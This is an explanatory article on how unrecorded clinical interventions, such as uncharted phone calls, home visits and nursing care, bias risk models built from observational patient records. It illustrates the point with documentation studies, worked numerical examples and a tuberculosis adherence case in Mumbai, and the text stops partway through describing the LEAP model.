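# How unrecorded clinical interventions bias risk models trained on observational records

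## Risk models, patient records and what the records leave out

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses recorded data to estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome, such as death or a missed course of medicine. Developers build one from the files of past patients. Each file supplies some features (age, blood pressure, earlier admissions) and a label, the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict. Developers then fit the model by adjusting it until its estimates match the labels as closely as possible. Most of these files are observational, meaning they come from ordinary care, in which staff treated people as they saw fit, rather than from an experiment. They also leave out much of what staff did. Suppose a nurse is worried about a patient and phones him twice but doesn't record the calls, and the patient recovers. In the data he looks like someone who was never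 in much danger, and a model fitted to enough such files will underestimate the risk for similar patients.

The estimates matter because health workers have limited time. Killian, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* that one health worker in Indian tuberculosis care may be responsible for more than a hundred patients, far more than anyone can visit in a day. A model ranks such patients from highest risk to lowest, and the worker starts at the top, so patients near the bottom wait or get no attention.

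### Which risk the number refers to

Suppose a dental practice wants to predict which patients will miss their next appointment. The receptionist phones everyone who missed their last one. Without her call, 40% of those people would miss the next appointment too, but with it only 15% do. The 40% is their untreated risk, the chance of the bad outcome if the patient does not receive the intervention. An intervention is anything staff do to improve a patient's outcome, from a reminder text to intensive care. The 15% is their risk under current care, the chance of the bad outcome if everyone carries on as before. The receptionist's habit of phoning is the treatment policy, meaning the rules and routines staff used to decide who received what while the data were being collected.

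A model trained on the appointment book will give these patients a risk of about 15%, and it may do very well on the two usual tests. One is calibration, the match between predicted percentages and observed frequencies, which here means that about 15 in 100 of the patients who score 15% miss their appointment. The other is discrimination, which is whether patients who miss an appointment tend to score higher than those who come. Neither test would reveal a problem, because the test data and the training data come from the same months, when the practice was phoning patients. The 15% becomes misleading when the practice manager reads it as a reason to stop the calls.

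*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with real scores that doctors use. If developers ignore treatment when they build a model, its predictions hold only while the old treatment policy continues. A low score may then mean that similar patients received good care, as in the much-cited case of pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them. For a patient with a high score, the model contains no estimate of what more aggressive care would achieve, because that care would differ from current care. Ideally, a doctor and patient would have a prediction of the risk under each option they are considering, which van Geloven and colleagues call prediction under interventions.

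Killian and colleagues point out that a model of risk under current care can still be valid for deciding who should get help beyond what workers normally provide. The dental practice could safely use the scores to send a second reminder to patients who score highest despite the usual phone call, but not to decide whom the receptionist should stop phoning.

### Recorded, left out, or never written down

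Whether an analyst can get from risk under current care to untreated risk depends first on what the data hold about treatment.

Even in the easiest case, where the record shows who received the intervention and the developers include it as a predictor, a model can mislead. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of the PREDICT model, which estimates five-year cardiovascular risk from the primary care data of more than 400,000 New Zealanders and includes blood pressure medication as a predictor. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model estimates a risk of 15%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the estimate to 11%, but this does not mean that she should stop taking it. People on the medication were more likely to have a history of hypertension, which raises cardiovascular risk and is not included in the model. This is confounding by indication, in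 which the reason for the treatment is also a cause of the outcome. The error is serious, but analysts can try to correct it because the data show who took the drug and may also show why.

Developers sometimes leave out an intervention that the data contain. The team behind QRISK3, a score that British general practitioners use when deciding about statins, ignored statins that patients began during follow-up. Its percentages are therefore estimates of risk if people go on starting statins as they did before. A later analyst with the prescription data could reverse that modelling choice.

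An unrecorded intervention is one that took place but left no usable trace in the data. The standard methods for estimating a treatment's effect from observational data all begin by separating treated from untreated patients. They then make the two groups comparable, for instance by matching patients on their characteristics or giving some patients more weight. Without a record of treatment, analysts cannot form these groups, and adding patients or using a more flexible algorithm does not supply the missing information. Van Geloven and colleagues list information on starting and stopping treatment among the requirements for prediction under interventions. Killian and colleagues studied a tuberculosis program whose health workers did not routinely log their texts, calls and visits to patients. They found that the established techniques "crucially require exact knowledge of when interventions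 were carried out".

In practice, many interventions are only partly recorded. A patchy contact log, for example, is a surrogate record, an error-prone attempt to capture the intervention. An entry probably means that someone called, but a blank may mean either that nobody called or that someone did and didn't log it.

### Phone calls and home visits

To learn how much care goes unrecorded, researchers have to compare the patient record with a second source, such as a bedside observer, a recording, a switchboard log or the family's account.

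Phone calls with patients can easily go unrecorded. *Documentation of after-hours telephone contacts by family medicine residents* (1989) compared a university operator's logbook with the slips that trainee doctors were supposed to file after each call. Over ten weeks, the trainees documented 38% of the calls. They documented calls about young children more often, and rates varied considerably between trainees. For *Patient safety in after-hours telephone medicine*, Killip, Ireson and colleagues (2007) interviewed 64 patients who had called one Kentucky family practice after hours. Only 5% of the callers' charts contained a telephone note. Both studies are small and old, and both concern trainees at night, so neither gives a rate for a modern clinic, but they show how many calls can go unrecorded when they take place away from the chart.

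Records are more complete when the phone call is itself the appointment. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (2026) examined recorded calls between general practitioners and patients for "safety-netting", or advice on when to seek further help. When doctors gave such advice, they wrote it down for 58.2% of problems, compared with 45.0% in an archive of face-to-face consultations from 2014–15. Two-thirds of the doctors were audibly typing as they talked.

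When a log shows no home visit, either none took place or nobody recorded it. *Process Evaluation of Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trials of Digital Adherence Technologies* (Madden, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) covers tuberculosis programmes in five countries where the digital platform logged support actions, including home visits. Visits were logged for 25% of participants in Tanzania, 8% in South Africa and at most 1% in Ethiopia, the Philippines and Ukraine. They may have been that rare, since staff shortages limited visits outside Tanzania. But health workers in the Philippines also had to enter similar information into two systems, and may have left some visits unrecorded.

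Records can also overstate the care that patients received. *Lessons from implementation research on community management of Possible Serious Bacterial Infection* (2021) describes a study in Palwal district in northern India, where researchers phoned families after each scheduled postnatal visit. Of 2,001 mothers with newborns, 336 (17%) had received no visit at all, according to their families. The community health workers' official returns showed at least some visits for every pair, but the workers had shared returns for only 1,475 of 3,254 births and said that they had not shared the incomplete ones. An analyst relying on the shared returns would therefore count visits that some families said never happened.

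### At the bedside

Hospital records are much denser. Rossetti (2026) cites a finding that hospital nurses enter an average of one data point a minute into the flowsheet, the running grid of measurements and checks in the electronic record. Even so, most nursing may go unrecorded. In *If it is not recorded, it has not been done!*, De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues (2010) observed the day-shift care of 21 patients having major abdominal surgery in an Italian hospital, over their first six days, and then audited the nursing records. The records contained 40% of the activities observed, including 47% of technical interventions and 3% of patient teaching.

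They found that records matched the care given significantly less well on days when nurses did more, which is their most worrying finding for anyone building a risk model. Omissions that grow with the amount of care are harder to correct than a steady, random loss of 60%, which an analyst could offset by scaling up the recorded care, since the busiest days are plausibly the days when patients needed the most.

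For *Investigating the (mis)match between electronic health records and actual nursing work*, Vanthienen, Martin and Depaire (2026) spent 119.75 hours following nurses on a urology ward and a neurology ward in Belgium. They counted 1,435 nursing interventions and 393 entries in the electronic record. The raw ratio exaggerates the gap, because one entry can cover several acts and because many of the interventions were handovers and conversations with colleagues. However, a nurse on the wards said that 12 of the 59 types of intervention observed are never recorded. One of the 12 was keeping the patient's surroundings safe, which nurses did 79 times. When this work prevents an accident, the record shows no accident and no sign of the work that prevented it.

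Vital signs, by contrast, reached the record almost at once, because the monitoring equipment is connected to it. The record is therefore likely to include a worrying blood pressure reading but may well omit the nurse's response. The timing of entries is also unreliable. Of the 313 entries that Vanthienen and colleagues could link to an act, 23% were simultaneous with it. When they linked another 240 acts by assuming that each matched the nearest plausible entry, 46% of the enlarged set fell more than ten minutes from the act. Such gaps hardly matter for a model that predicts six-month outcomes, but in one that forecasts deterioration over the next few hours, they can make a treatment given before the prediction appear to come after it, or the reverse.

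Preventive work seems especially likely to go unrecorded. In *Oncology nurses' perceptions of barriers and facilitators to CAUTI prevention* (2026), an interview study about urinary catheter infections, a nurse with 25 years' experience said that the ward's practice had improved "but we don't record it". Routine physical care is better recorded. *Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit* (2021) cites a comparison by Inan and Dinç in which, 77.6% of the time, the records matched the hygiene care patients received.

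### What doctors say and what they write

Much of medical care is talk, and recordings make it possible to check how much of it is written in the notes. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. Reviewers identified 1,230 points important enough that leaving them out of the notes could harm the patient or delay discharge. The notes omitted 28.3% of these points and got another 4.1% wrong, in one case recording that a catheter should stay in after the team had said it should come out. Some of the missing plans were presumably recorded elsewhere, such as in a drug order or theatre booking, so the omission rate does not measure how much treatment was missed. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% among the junior doctors who wrote the notes, and the length of their experience made no detectable difference. Notes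 on older patients were more accurate.

General practice records seem to have similar gaps. Edwards, Bennett-Britton and colleagues (2021), in *Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations*, compared recordings of 295 consultations in the west of England with the notes the doctors made afterwards. The doctors gave safety-netting advice for 242 problems and wrote it down for 99 of them, or 40.9%. One doctor wrote it down 86.7% of the time, and others never did. Doctors documented the advice for about half of problems when the patient raised only one, and for about a third when the patient raised several, so here too the records were less complete when there was more work to do. In five consultations, the notes contained advice that nobody had heard the doctor give.

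These rates vary widely by setting. *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care* (2024) cites a Flemish study of 77 filmed out-of-hours consultations for respiratory infections, in which doctors gave such advice aloud in 76.6% and documented it in 14.5%. The English out-of-hours service in the same paper documented advice in 77.6% of its 2014–15 consultations. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared 49 recorded visits at American veterans' clinics with their notes and judged that 31 of the notes accurately reflected the issues patients raised.

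Lack of time is the reason staff give most readily for not recording interventions, but it is not the only one. Palliative care staff interviewed for *Is it recorded in the notes?* (2011) said that long conversations about dying are hard to reduce to a line on a form. They tended to write down whatever a colleague would need to know on the next visit, which is sensible for patient care but was never meant to produce training data.

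### Data diligence in Rajasthan

The records discussed so far omit care that patients received. In places with few resources, the features and labels may be unreliable too. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of this problem. The researchers worked with Khushi Baby, a non-profit organisation in the Indian state of Rajasthan, on data from 74 auxiliary nurse midwives. Each midwife looks after roughly 200 women and infants across four or five villages and holds a health camp in each village in turn.

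The state's database contained fewer than half of the maternal and child deaths that officials would expect, so a model of maternal death trained on it would lack the correct label for many of the women who died. Recorded blood pressures clustered on round values and showed suspiciously little hypertension. Urine tests were recorded as normal at a high rate, although many camps had no private toilet and staff often never asked the women for a sample. Some midwives seemed to have very few patients, and the researchers could not tell from the digital data whether this was true or entries were missing. A comparison with the state database showed that large parts of these midwives' data had never reached the digital system, and the researchers dropped eight midwives from the analysis.

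For the other 66, the team built a score from 11 rules supplied by the organisation's staff. Five rules cover known bad habits, such as a high share of readings at exactly 120/80 or 110/70. Six cover contradictions, such as "no equipment available" for one woman and a fetal heart rate recorded for the next. Fixed cut-offs flagged either everybody or nobody, and anomaly-detection software failed because poor data were too common to stand out, so the team compared each midwife with her peers. For each rule, they placed her monthly percentage within the distribution of all midwives' percentages and read off a probability of carelessness between 0 and 1. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the 11 squared probabilities, which ranges from 0 for a flawless month to about 3.3.

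Field monitors then watched randomly chosen midwives for a week each. The monitors agreed with the score in 24 of 36 cases (67%). In another six, the score was bad but the monitor was satisfied. The researchers found signs of carelessness in that week's entries and counted these cases as successes too, which raised their success rate to about 84%. The higher figure deserves less weight because the score and the check both rely on the midwives' entries.

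"Diligence" is also a slightly unfair word for what the score measures, because Karunasena and colleagues attribute poor data to overwork, thin training on the software, conflicting incentives, low pay and missing equipment. They abandoned an early set of rules partly because some measured whether patients had gone for tests at a health centre, which the midwives did not control. Rules also could not catch every failure. Someone present at the camp discovered that one midwife had filled in urine results from past experience without running the tests, and the researchers concluded that nobody could have detected this from the data.

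## How an unrecorded intervention lowers a patient's apparent risk

A model underestimates risk more when an unrecorded intervention reached more patients or helped them more.

Take a group of patients who look alike in the record, say women over 70 with one earlier hospital admission. Nurses visited some of them at home, and nobody logged the visits. The share they visited is the group's coverage. For a woman who had a visit, the reduction is her risk without it minus her risk with it, in percentage points. The data show only what share of the whole group had the bad outcome, and that observed risk follows a simple identity:

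observed risk = untreated risk − (coverage × average reduction among the patients reached)

If the nurses visited nobody, the group's risk would equal its untreated risk. Visits lower the risk of the women who receive them by some average amount and leave the other women's risk unchanged. Since the visited women make up a share of the group equal to the coverage, the group's risk falls by the coverage times the average reduction. This identity holds even if the visited women differ from the others. If the nurses chose the frailest women, the reduction is the average for frail women, which may be larger than the rest of the group would get. The derivation assumes that a visit to one patient doesn't change the others' risk, which may be false for an infectious disease.

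When a treatment is recorded, analysts can estimate a patient's risk both with and without it. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Prediction meets causal inference* for 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, a model that ignored transplants gave a 43% chance of dying within ten years. Four methods of estimating the risk if nobody received a transplant gave 59–62%, so transplants lowered the apparent risk by an estimated 16–19 percentage points. The higher figures assume that the data capture everything that influenced both who got a transplant and who died, and the model is an illustration with only two predictors. Without a record of the transplants, an analyst could have calculated the 43% but not the higher figures.

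In the extreme case, staff treat every patient in a dangerous condition and the treatment always works, so the observed risk is zero. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, point out that an algorithm will then score the symptoms that prompted the treatment as low-risk, and illustrate this with simulated flu patients.

Most interventions prevent only some of the bad outcomes that would otherwise occur. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) simulated patients with an average untreated risk of 20% and gave treatment mainly to those at higher risk. When treatment cut the odds of the outcome by 20% and reached a quarter of patients, 96% of the bad outcomes expected without treatment still happened. When it cut the odds by 70% and reached three quarters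 of patients, only 49% did. Failing to record a weak or rare intervention can therefore do little harm to the model.

### When two groups swap places

A model that understated everyone's risk in proportion would still put patients in the right order, and the order is what a busy health worker uses. The order goes wrong when help is concentrated on the patients who need it. Suppose group A has a higher untreated risk than group B. Group A will look safer than group B if

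(coverage × reduction in A) − (coverage × reduction in B) > untreated risk of A − untreated risk of B

Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, with an untreated risk of 40% in group A and 15% in group B. A home visit cuts a patient's risk by three quarters. The health workers know their patients well, so they visit 900 patients in group A and none in group B. Each visit in group A lowers the patient's risk from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 30 points. Because 90% of group A is visited, the group's average risk falls by 27 points, which is more than the 25 points separating the groups. The observed risk is therefore 13% in group A and 15% in group B.

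A manager then uses a model trained on these data to assign the 900 visits to the patients with the higher scores, who are all in group B.

| Who gets the 900 visits | Bad outcomes in group A | Bad outcomes in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Group A (the workers' choice) | 130 | 150 | 280 |
| Patients drawn at random | 265 | 99 | 364 |
| Group B (the model's ranking) | 400 | 49 | 449 |

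The change adds about 169 bad outcomes for the same number of visits, because a visit prevents 0.30 bad outcomes on average in group A and only 0.11 in group B. Choosing patients at random would have been better than following the model. Killian and colleagues give the same warning about tuberculosis care, where using a model that ignores past interventions can take help away from the patients who benefit most.

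This example needs fairly extreme numbers to reverse the order of the groups. The workers must visit more than 83% of group A. If the visits cut risk by 60% instead of 75%, the groups would stay in the right order even if the workers visited everyone in group A. The order reverses more easily when the groups start closer together. With untreated risks of 20% and 15%, visits that halve the risk need to reach just over half of the first group.

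The observed risks can mislead well before the two groups swap order. At 80% coverage they are 16% and 15%. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 25 points to one, and a manager looking at those scores would see little reason to favour group A.

If the workers had spread their visits evenly, and each visit cut risk by the same proportion, the ranking could not have changed. Pajouheshnia and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. They took a model that predicted untreated risk correctly and tested it on data in which half the patients had received a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. Among untreated patients, the model's discrimination was 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Treatment given at random barely changed this (0.66), but treatment aimed at high-risk patients lowered it to 0.63, and to 0.59 when the treatment also worked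 better in patients at higher risk. So the better staff are at finding the patients who need them, the more they change the ranking that a later model will learn from the outcomes.

However, staff don't always favour high-risk patients. In the dialysis data, younger patients were more likely to get a transplant, so the gap between observed risk and risk without a transplant was larger at 50 than at 70. A model that ignores transplants ranks the two ages correctly but exaggerates the difference in their risk.

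Also, in at least one real case, ignoring treatment hardly affected the ranking. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) studied 710 men in Turin with prostate cancer that had not spread, 42.5% of whom had their prostate removed within six months. The researchers fitted a model of later spread that ignored the surgery, then simulated what would have happened without any operations. In the simulated cohort, the model scored 0.83 for discrimination, against 0.84 for a model refitted to that cohort. The identity suggests that the difference was small because surgery would have lowered the average risk by only about 15% of its value. Surgery appeared to cut the rate of spread by about a third, with a wide margin of error that included no effect, and fewer than half the men had it.

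The simulation is limited by the quality of its data. In the same records, surgery was also associated with a 61% lower rate of death from other causes, which a prostate operation is unlikely to have achieved. Surgeons had probably chosen healthier men in ways that the records only partly captured. The study is still a useful check on the worked example because it shows that ignoring a treatment doesn't necessarily disrupt a model's ranking of patients.

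### Different groups, identical records

An analyst cannot work out the untreated risk from an observed risk of 13% alone, because the identity has three unknowns on its right-hand side and many combinations of them give 13%. Each group in this table would have the same record.

| Untreated risk | Coverage | Effect of the intervention on risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0% | any | 13% |
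| 20% | 70% | cuts it by half | 13% |
| 26% | 100% | cuts it by half | 13% |
| 40% | 90% | cuts it by three quarters | 13% |
| 10% | 60% | raises it by half | 13% |

The patients in the first row would be safe without the visits, while those in the fourth row are in serious danger and are doing well because of them. If the two groups have the same recorded features as well as the same outcomes, no calculation on those data can tell them apart.

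Adding patients doesn't help identify which of the five rows is correct. Going from 1,000 patients to a million shrinks the margin of error around the 13% from about two percentage points to less than a tenth of a point, but all five rows fit the million patients as well as they fit the thousand.

A more powerful algorithm can divide patients into smaller, more precise groups, but each group still has its own equation with the same three unknowns. The added precision may even do harm. In the worked example, a crude model that couldn't distinguish group A from group B would give all 2,000 patients a risk of 14%. A manager relying on it would have no reason to prefer either group and might allocate the visits roughly at random, which would result in 364 bad outcomes. A more powerful model would detect the real difference between 13% and 15%, and a manager who followed it would end up with 449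 bad outcomes.

As at the dental practice, high accuracy is not reassuring here. A model that gave the correct untreated risks of 40% and 15% would fail the usual calibration check, because only 13% of group A had a bad outcome and the model would seem to overestimate their risk threefold. A developer who chose between the two models by calibration would reject the one that could safely be used to redirect the visits.

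*The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable* (2012) notes that when the treatment is unobserved, analysts cannot recover its effect even if they have all the variables they would normally adjust for. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment*, likewise state that the average effect of a hidden treatment is not identifiable without additional assumptions, meaning that different effects are compatible with the same data. Their solution needs two imperfect measurements related to the treatment. Every solution needs information beyond the features and outcomes, such as an incomplete log of treatments, knowledge of when workers tend to visit, or a trial's estimate of the risk reduction combined with the known share of patients treated.

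A related bias, confounding by indication, arises when the treatment is recorded but some of the reasons for it are not. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of homelessness services, where the data show who received housing, but caseworkers also acted on things they learned in conversation and never logged. Suppose that among people with the same survey answers, half have an untreated risk of 60% and half have a risk of 20%, for an average of 40%, and that caseworkers house the higher-risk half. An analyst who looks only at the people who went without housing will find a risk of 20%. The resulting score gives too little priority to people with the unrecorded circumstances that had led caseworkers to provide housing.

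This error is in the same direction as the error from unrecorded visits. But the analyst in the housing case at least knows who went without help, and can estimate how strong the hidden reasons would have to be to change the result.

### Before and after the prediction

In the cases so far, staff intervened after the model made its prediction, and this changed the label. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call it treatment drop-in when a patient starts treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. A longer interval between the two gives staff more opportunities to intervene, so an intervention with low coverage over a week may have high coverage over a year.

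An intervention that comes before the prediction changes the features rather than the label. Killian and colleagues describe a tuberculosis patient who misses a week of doses, hears from a health worker, and then takes the medicine for a week. If the model predicts at the end of the first week, the contact comes after the features are recorded but before the label is, so the patient becomes a training example in which missed doses are followed by good adherence. If the model predicts at the end of the second week, the features show good adherence, just as they would for someone who had never needed a reminder.

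Whether the second situation leads to an error depends on how long the help lasts. If the health worker solved the patient's problem for good, the good week reflects a real fall in risk and the lower score is correct. If the patient takes the medicine only while someone keeps checking, the model groups him with people who manage on their own, and his score will be too low once the checking stops. The same worker often does both, contacting a patient before the prediction and continuing afterwards, which makes the features and the label both look better than they would have without her.

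Features altered by earlier events can mislead even when those events are recorded. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven and colleagues cite a model of Covid-19 deaths, fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and so attributed part of the harm from smoking to those diseases. The researchers behind the model had warned against interpreting it causally, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

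### Interventions that do nothing or do harm

If an intervention has no effect, the observed risk equals the untreated risk, no matter how many patients receive it. A model trained on these data estimates the untreated risk correctly, though only by luck, so failing to record the intervention doesn't bias its scores.

A harmful intervention makes the reduction negative, so patients appear to be at higher risk than they would be without it. The last row of the earlier table could describe hospital patients with a 10% risk of falling at night. If nurses give 60% of them a sedative that raises the risk by half, 13% will fall. If staff then take the higher score as a reason to manage these patients more closely, and give more sedatives as part of that, they will cause more falls.

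The reduction is also an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. If an intervention lowers the risk of half the patients who receive it and raises the risk of the other half by the same amount, the group's observed risk equals its untreated risk, even though every patient's risk changed.

Staff mostly choose interventions they believe will help, so apparent risk will usually be too low. This assumes that their judgement is usually right, which the outcome data alone can't confirm.

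### Uneven coverage

The share of patients who receive an intervention depends on staffing, distance, language and local habit as well as on need. Suppose the patients at two clinics all have an untreated risk of 30%, and an unrecorded phone call halves that risk. The observed risk is 18% at a clinic that calls 80% of its patients and 27% at one that calls 20%.

A model that includes the clinic as a feature will rank the second clinic's patients highest. That ranking is correct under current care, but a manager who responds by moving staff from the first clinic to the second will gain nothing, because a call prevents 0.15 bad outcomes on average at either clinic. If the developers leave the clinic out, perhaps so that the model can be used elsewhere, the model will give everyone a score of 22.5%, which is too high for the first clinic and too low for the second. It is also too low for a third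 clinic where nobody makes calls, since the true risk there is 30%.

Van Geloven and colleagues say that such a model can be used in a new place only if a similar proportion of patients start treatment as in the original data, in every subgroup that the predictors define. Matching the overall proportion treated isn't enough. Sperrin and colleagues note that a model developed where patients with severe heart failure are likely to get a transplant will perform poorly where few hearts are available.

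The same arithmetic applies to social groups. Suppose rough sleepers with a chronic illness have a 50% risk if untreated. A city outreach team reaches 80% of them and cuts the risk of those it reaches by three quarters, so the group's observed risk is 20%. Patients in stable housing get no outreach and have a 25% risk, so the rough sleepers look safer. The city could then cite their low score as a reason to close the outreach service that lowered their risk.

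When staff neglect a group of patients, the group's observed risk stays close to its untreated risk, so it is higher than that of an equally vulnerable group that gets good care. A model can then direct help towards the neglected group, but only if it has a feature that identifies the group. If developers remove such features to make the model fairer, the model averages the two groups together and understates the neglected group's risk.

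Users of a published model often cannot check any of this. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a systematic review of cardiovascular studies, found that developers rarely reported all the relevant treatments and hardly ever acknowledged changes in treatment. Checking coverage by clinic or social group would require even more detailed reporting.

### When risk under current care is the right number

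Many decisions leave the unrecorded intervention in place, and the ordinary model may be the right one for these. A hospital deciding how many beds to keep free for the 2,000 patients in the worked example should plan for 280 bad outcomes, since the visits will continue. Planning for the 550 expected without the visits would leave almost half the beds empty.

Sperrin and colleagues note that people make some decisions because of a risk without trying to change it, as when patients in palliative care and their families want to know what to expect. The dialysis patient may want both numbers. The 43% is a forecast that assumes transplants remain as available as in recent years, and comparing it with the 59–62% shows how much the prospect of a transplant lowers the risk.

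Estimating untreated risk is also not always useful. People planning pneumonia care don't need to know how many patients would die without oxygen. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest counting stable usual care as part of the background and deciding explicitly how to handle each treatment. A model meant to inform decisions about statins, for example, should estimate risk without statins but can leave other routine medicines as they are.

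Using a model to decide who should get extra help is more contested. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply to an article which held that a prediction model without causal reasoning "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". They consider this overstated and give the example of OxMIV, a tool that estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. A high score means a person remains at high risk despite standard treatment, and clinicians can respond with more frequent follow-up, treatment for substance misuse or help with housing. If trials have shown that an intervention lowers risk on average, it makes sense to offer it first to people whose risk is still high.

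The worked example supports them, within limits. Suppose the manager keeps the 900 visits in place and has money for a new phone service that cuts each patient's remaining risk by a fifth. Offering it to all of group A would prevent 26 bad outcomes and offering it to all of group B would prevent 30, so the model's ranking is correct for this decision. But the ranking hides differences within group A, whose 13% risk is an average over 900 visited patients at 10% and 100 unvisited patients at 40%. Those 100 people would gain more from the phone service than anyone else in either group, and the model can't identify them.

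A high score also doesn't show which kind of help will work. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* reviews models for conditions in which the immune system attacks the brain or spinal cord. It says that a prognosis under the care patients were observed to receive can inform monitoring and care planning, but not the choice of a particular therapy.

Ranking patients by untreated risk has a similar weakness, because the best use of a visit depends on how much it reduces risk. In the worked example, patients at higher untreated risk also benefit more, because a visit cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. *Making predictions under interventions* describes this pattern as common, since people at higher risk usually gain more while harms and costs stay fixed or rise more slowly. It gives this as the reasoning behind rules such as offering statins to people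 whose ten-year cardiovascular risk exceeds 10%. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) cites comparisons in which targeting by untreated risk performed competitively when benefit and risk were strongly correlated. But where a visit can't help the sickest patients, ranking by even a perfect estimate of untreated risk would send visits to the wrong people.

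## Calls, texts and home visits in tuberculosis care in Mumbai

Tuberculosis is usually curable, but the standard treatment is six months of daily pills, and patients who skip doses are more likely to die or develop drug-resistant tuberculosis. Health services have traditionally relied on directly observed treatment, in which a health worker watches the patient take each dose, but patients have to pay for the travel and some fear the stigma of the disease. Mumbai's tuberculosis office therefore adopted 99DOTS, a cheaper check based on a daily phone call. Killian and colleagues set out to train a risk model on 99DOTS data, which recorded patients' actions in detail but almost none of the health workers' responses.

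Each sleeve of pills in 99DOTS has a cover that hides a phone number behind every daily dose. Patients can't predict the number, so a call to it is evidence that they opened that day's pills. The free call turns the day green on the health worker's dashboard, where days without a call are red. Between February 2017 and September 2018, the system collected about 2.17 million dose records from 16,975 patients at 252 health centres. Two thirds of these records came from patients' calls, and health workers entered the rest by hand, for example after a network failure had kept a patient from calling.

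Staff responded to missed doses in steps. If a patient had not called by the afternoon, the patient and the health worker both got a text message. If the patient still hadn't called some time later, the worker phoned. If the patient didn't respond for several days, the worker might visit their home. Workers didn't routinely record these texts, calls and visits. The dashboard automatically logged any change a worker made to a patient's data, but this log was too sparse to use as a feature.

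### A missed week and a good week

Killian and colleagues had to keep cases like that of the patient described earlier out of the training data. He missed a week of doses, then took his pills for a week after an unrecorded contact. If that contact was a home visit, his low risk score would be a reason to send the worker to another patient instead, and he might go on missing doses.

They dealt with this by not training on periods when a visit could have affected the outcome. To identify those periods, they needed an intervention proxy, which is a rule for inferring from recorded data when an unrecorded intervention was likely.

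The researchers accounted only for home visits. Workers can't visit everyone, so a model that redirects visits will take them away from some patients. Calls and texts are cheap enough to continue for all patients, and the researchers reasoned that a model could safely leave them out if managers used it only to add more.

Official guidance gave the researchers little help in working out who had received a visit. India's 2005 guide required a visit after a single missed dose, but later guides leave the decision to the health worker. People in Mumbai told the researchers that workers prioritized patients who were missing doses. The researchers therefore used the dashboard's "Attention Required" level, the worker's main summary of how each patient was doing.

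A patient's level is either MEDIUM or HIGH, depending on how many doses they missed in the last seven days. It is MEDIUM for zero or one missed dose and HIGH for four or more. A patient who missed two or three keeps the previous day's level. If the log contains a note about the patient from the last seven days, the level is MEDIUM regardless of missed doses, but this exception affects fewer than 1% of the levels.

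Applied to the patient above, assuming that he had missed nothing before day 1 and that the worker visits on day 8, the rules give these levels:

| Day | What he does | Doses missed in the last seven days | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Misses every dose | 1 to 3 | MEDIUM |
| 4–7 | Misses every dose | 4 to 7 | HIGH |
| 8–10 | Takes every dose after the visit | 6 to 4 | HIGH |
| 11–12 | Takes every dose | 3, then 2 | HIGH |
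| 13 | Takes the dose | 1 | MEDIUM |

Killian and colleagues assumed that workers visited only HIGH patients. They then chose a prediction task in which, under that assumption, no visit could come between the prediction and the label:

1. Pick a day and keep only the patients who are MEDIUM on that day.
2. Use the seven days up to and including it as the features.
3. Set the label to 1 if the patient moves to HIGH at any time in the next seven days, and to 0 otherwise.

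A patient labeled 0 stayed at MEDIUM for the whole of the following week, so by assumption nobody visited him that week, and a visit during it can't explain the label. A patient who moves to HIGH on Thursday gets the label 1 at the end of that day, when the dashboard updates the level. The earliest he can be visited is Friday, which is too late to change the label.

In the table, a training example that ends on day 2 gets the label 1 because the patient moves to HIGH on day 4. An example that ends on day 7 would have paired seven missed doses with a good week, but the screen removes it because he is HIGH on that day. As a result, he appears in the data as a patient at risk instead of a safe one.

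### Results against the missed-dose rule

The researchers cut each patient's history into 14-day sequences, using the first seven days for features and the next seven for the label. They left out the first week and the last day of treatment, when patients are in contact with staff anyway. They dropped any sequence in which a worker had entered more than two doses by hand during the first seven days, since this suggested contact outside the system. They also dropped sequences with no missed doses in the first seven days. These were the majority, but they almost never led to HIGH, and no clinic would have the resources to visit patients who had missed no doses that week. This left 16,015 samples, of which 2,437 (15%) had the label 1.

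Their best model, a neural network called LEAP, reads the week of calls in order, along with 29 other features such as age band, treatment centre and how regular the patient's calls are. In one example, it raised its risk estimate for a patient who had missed two days and then called three times in one day, apparently to catch up.

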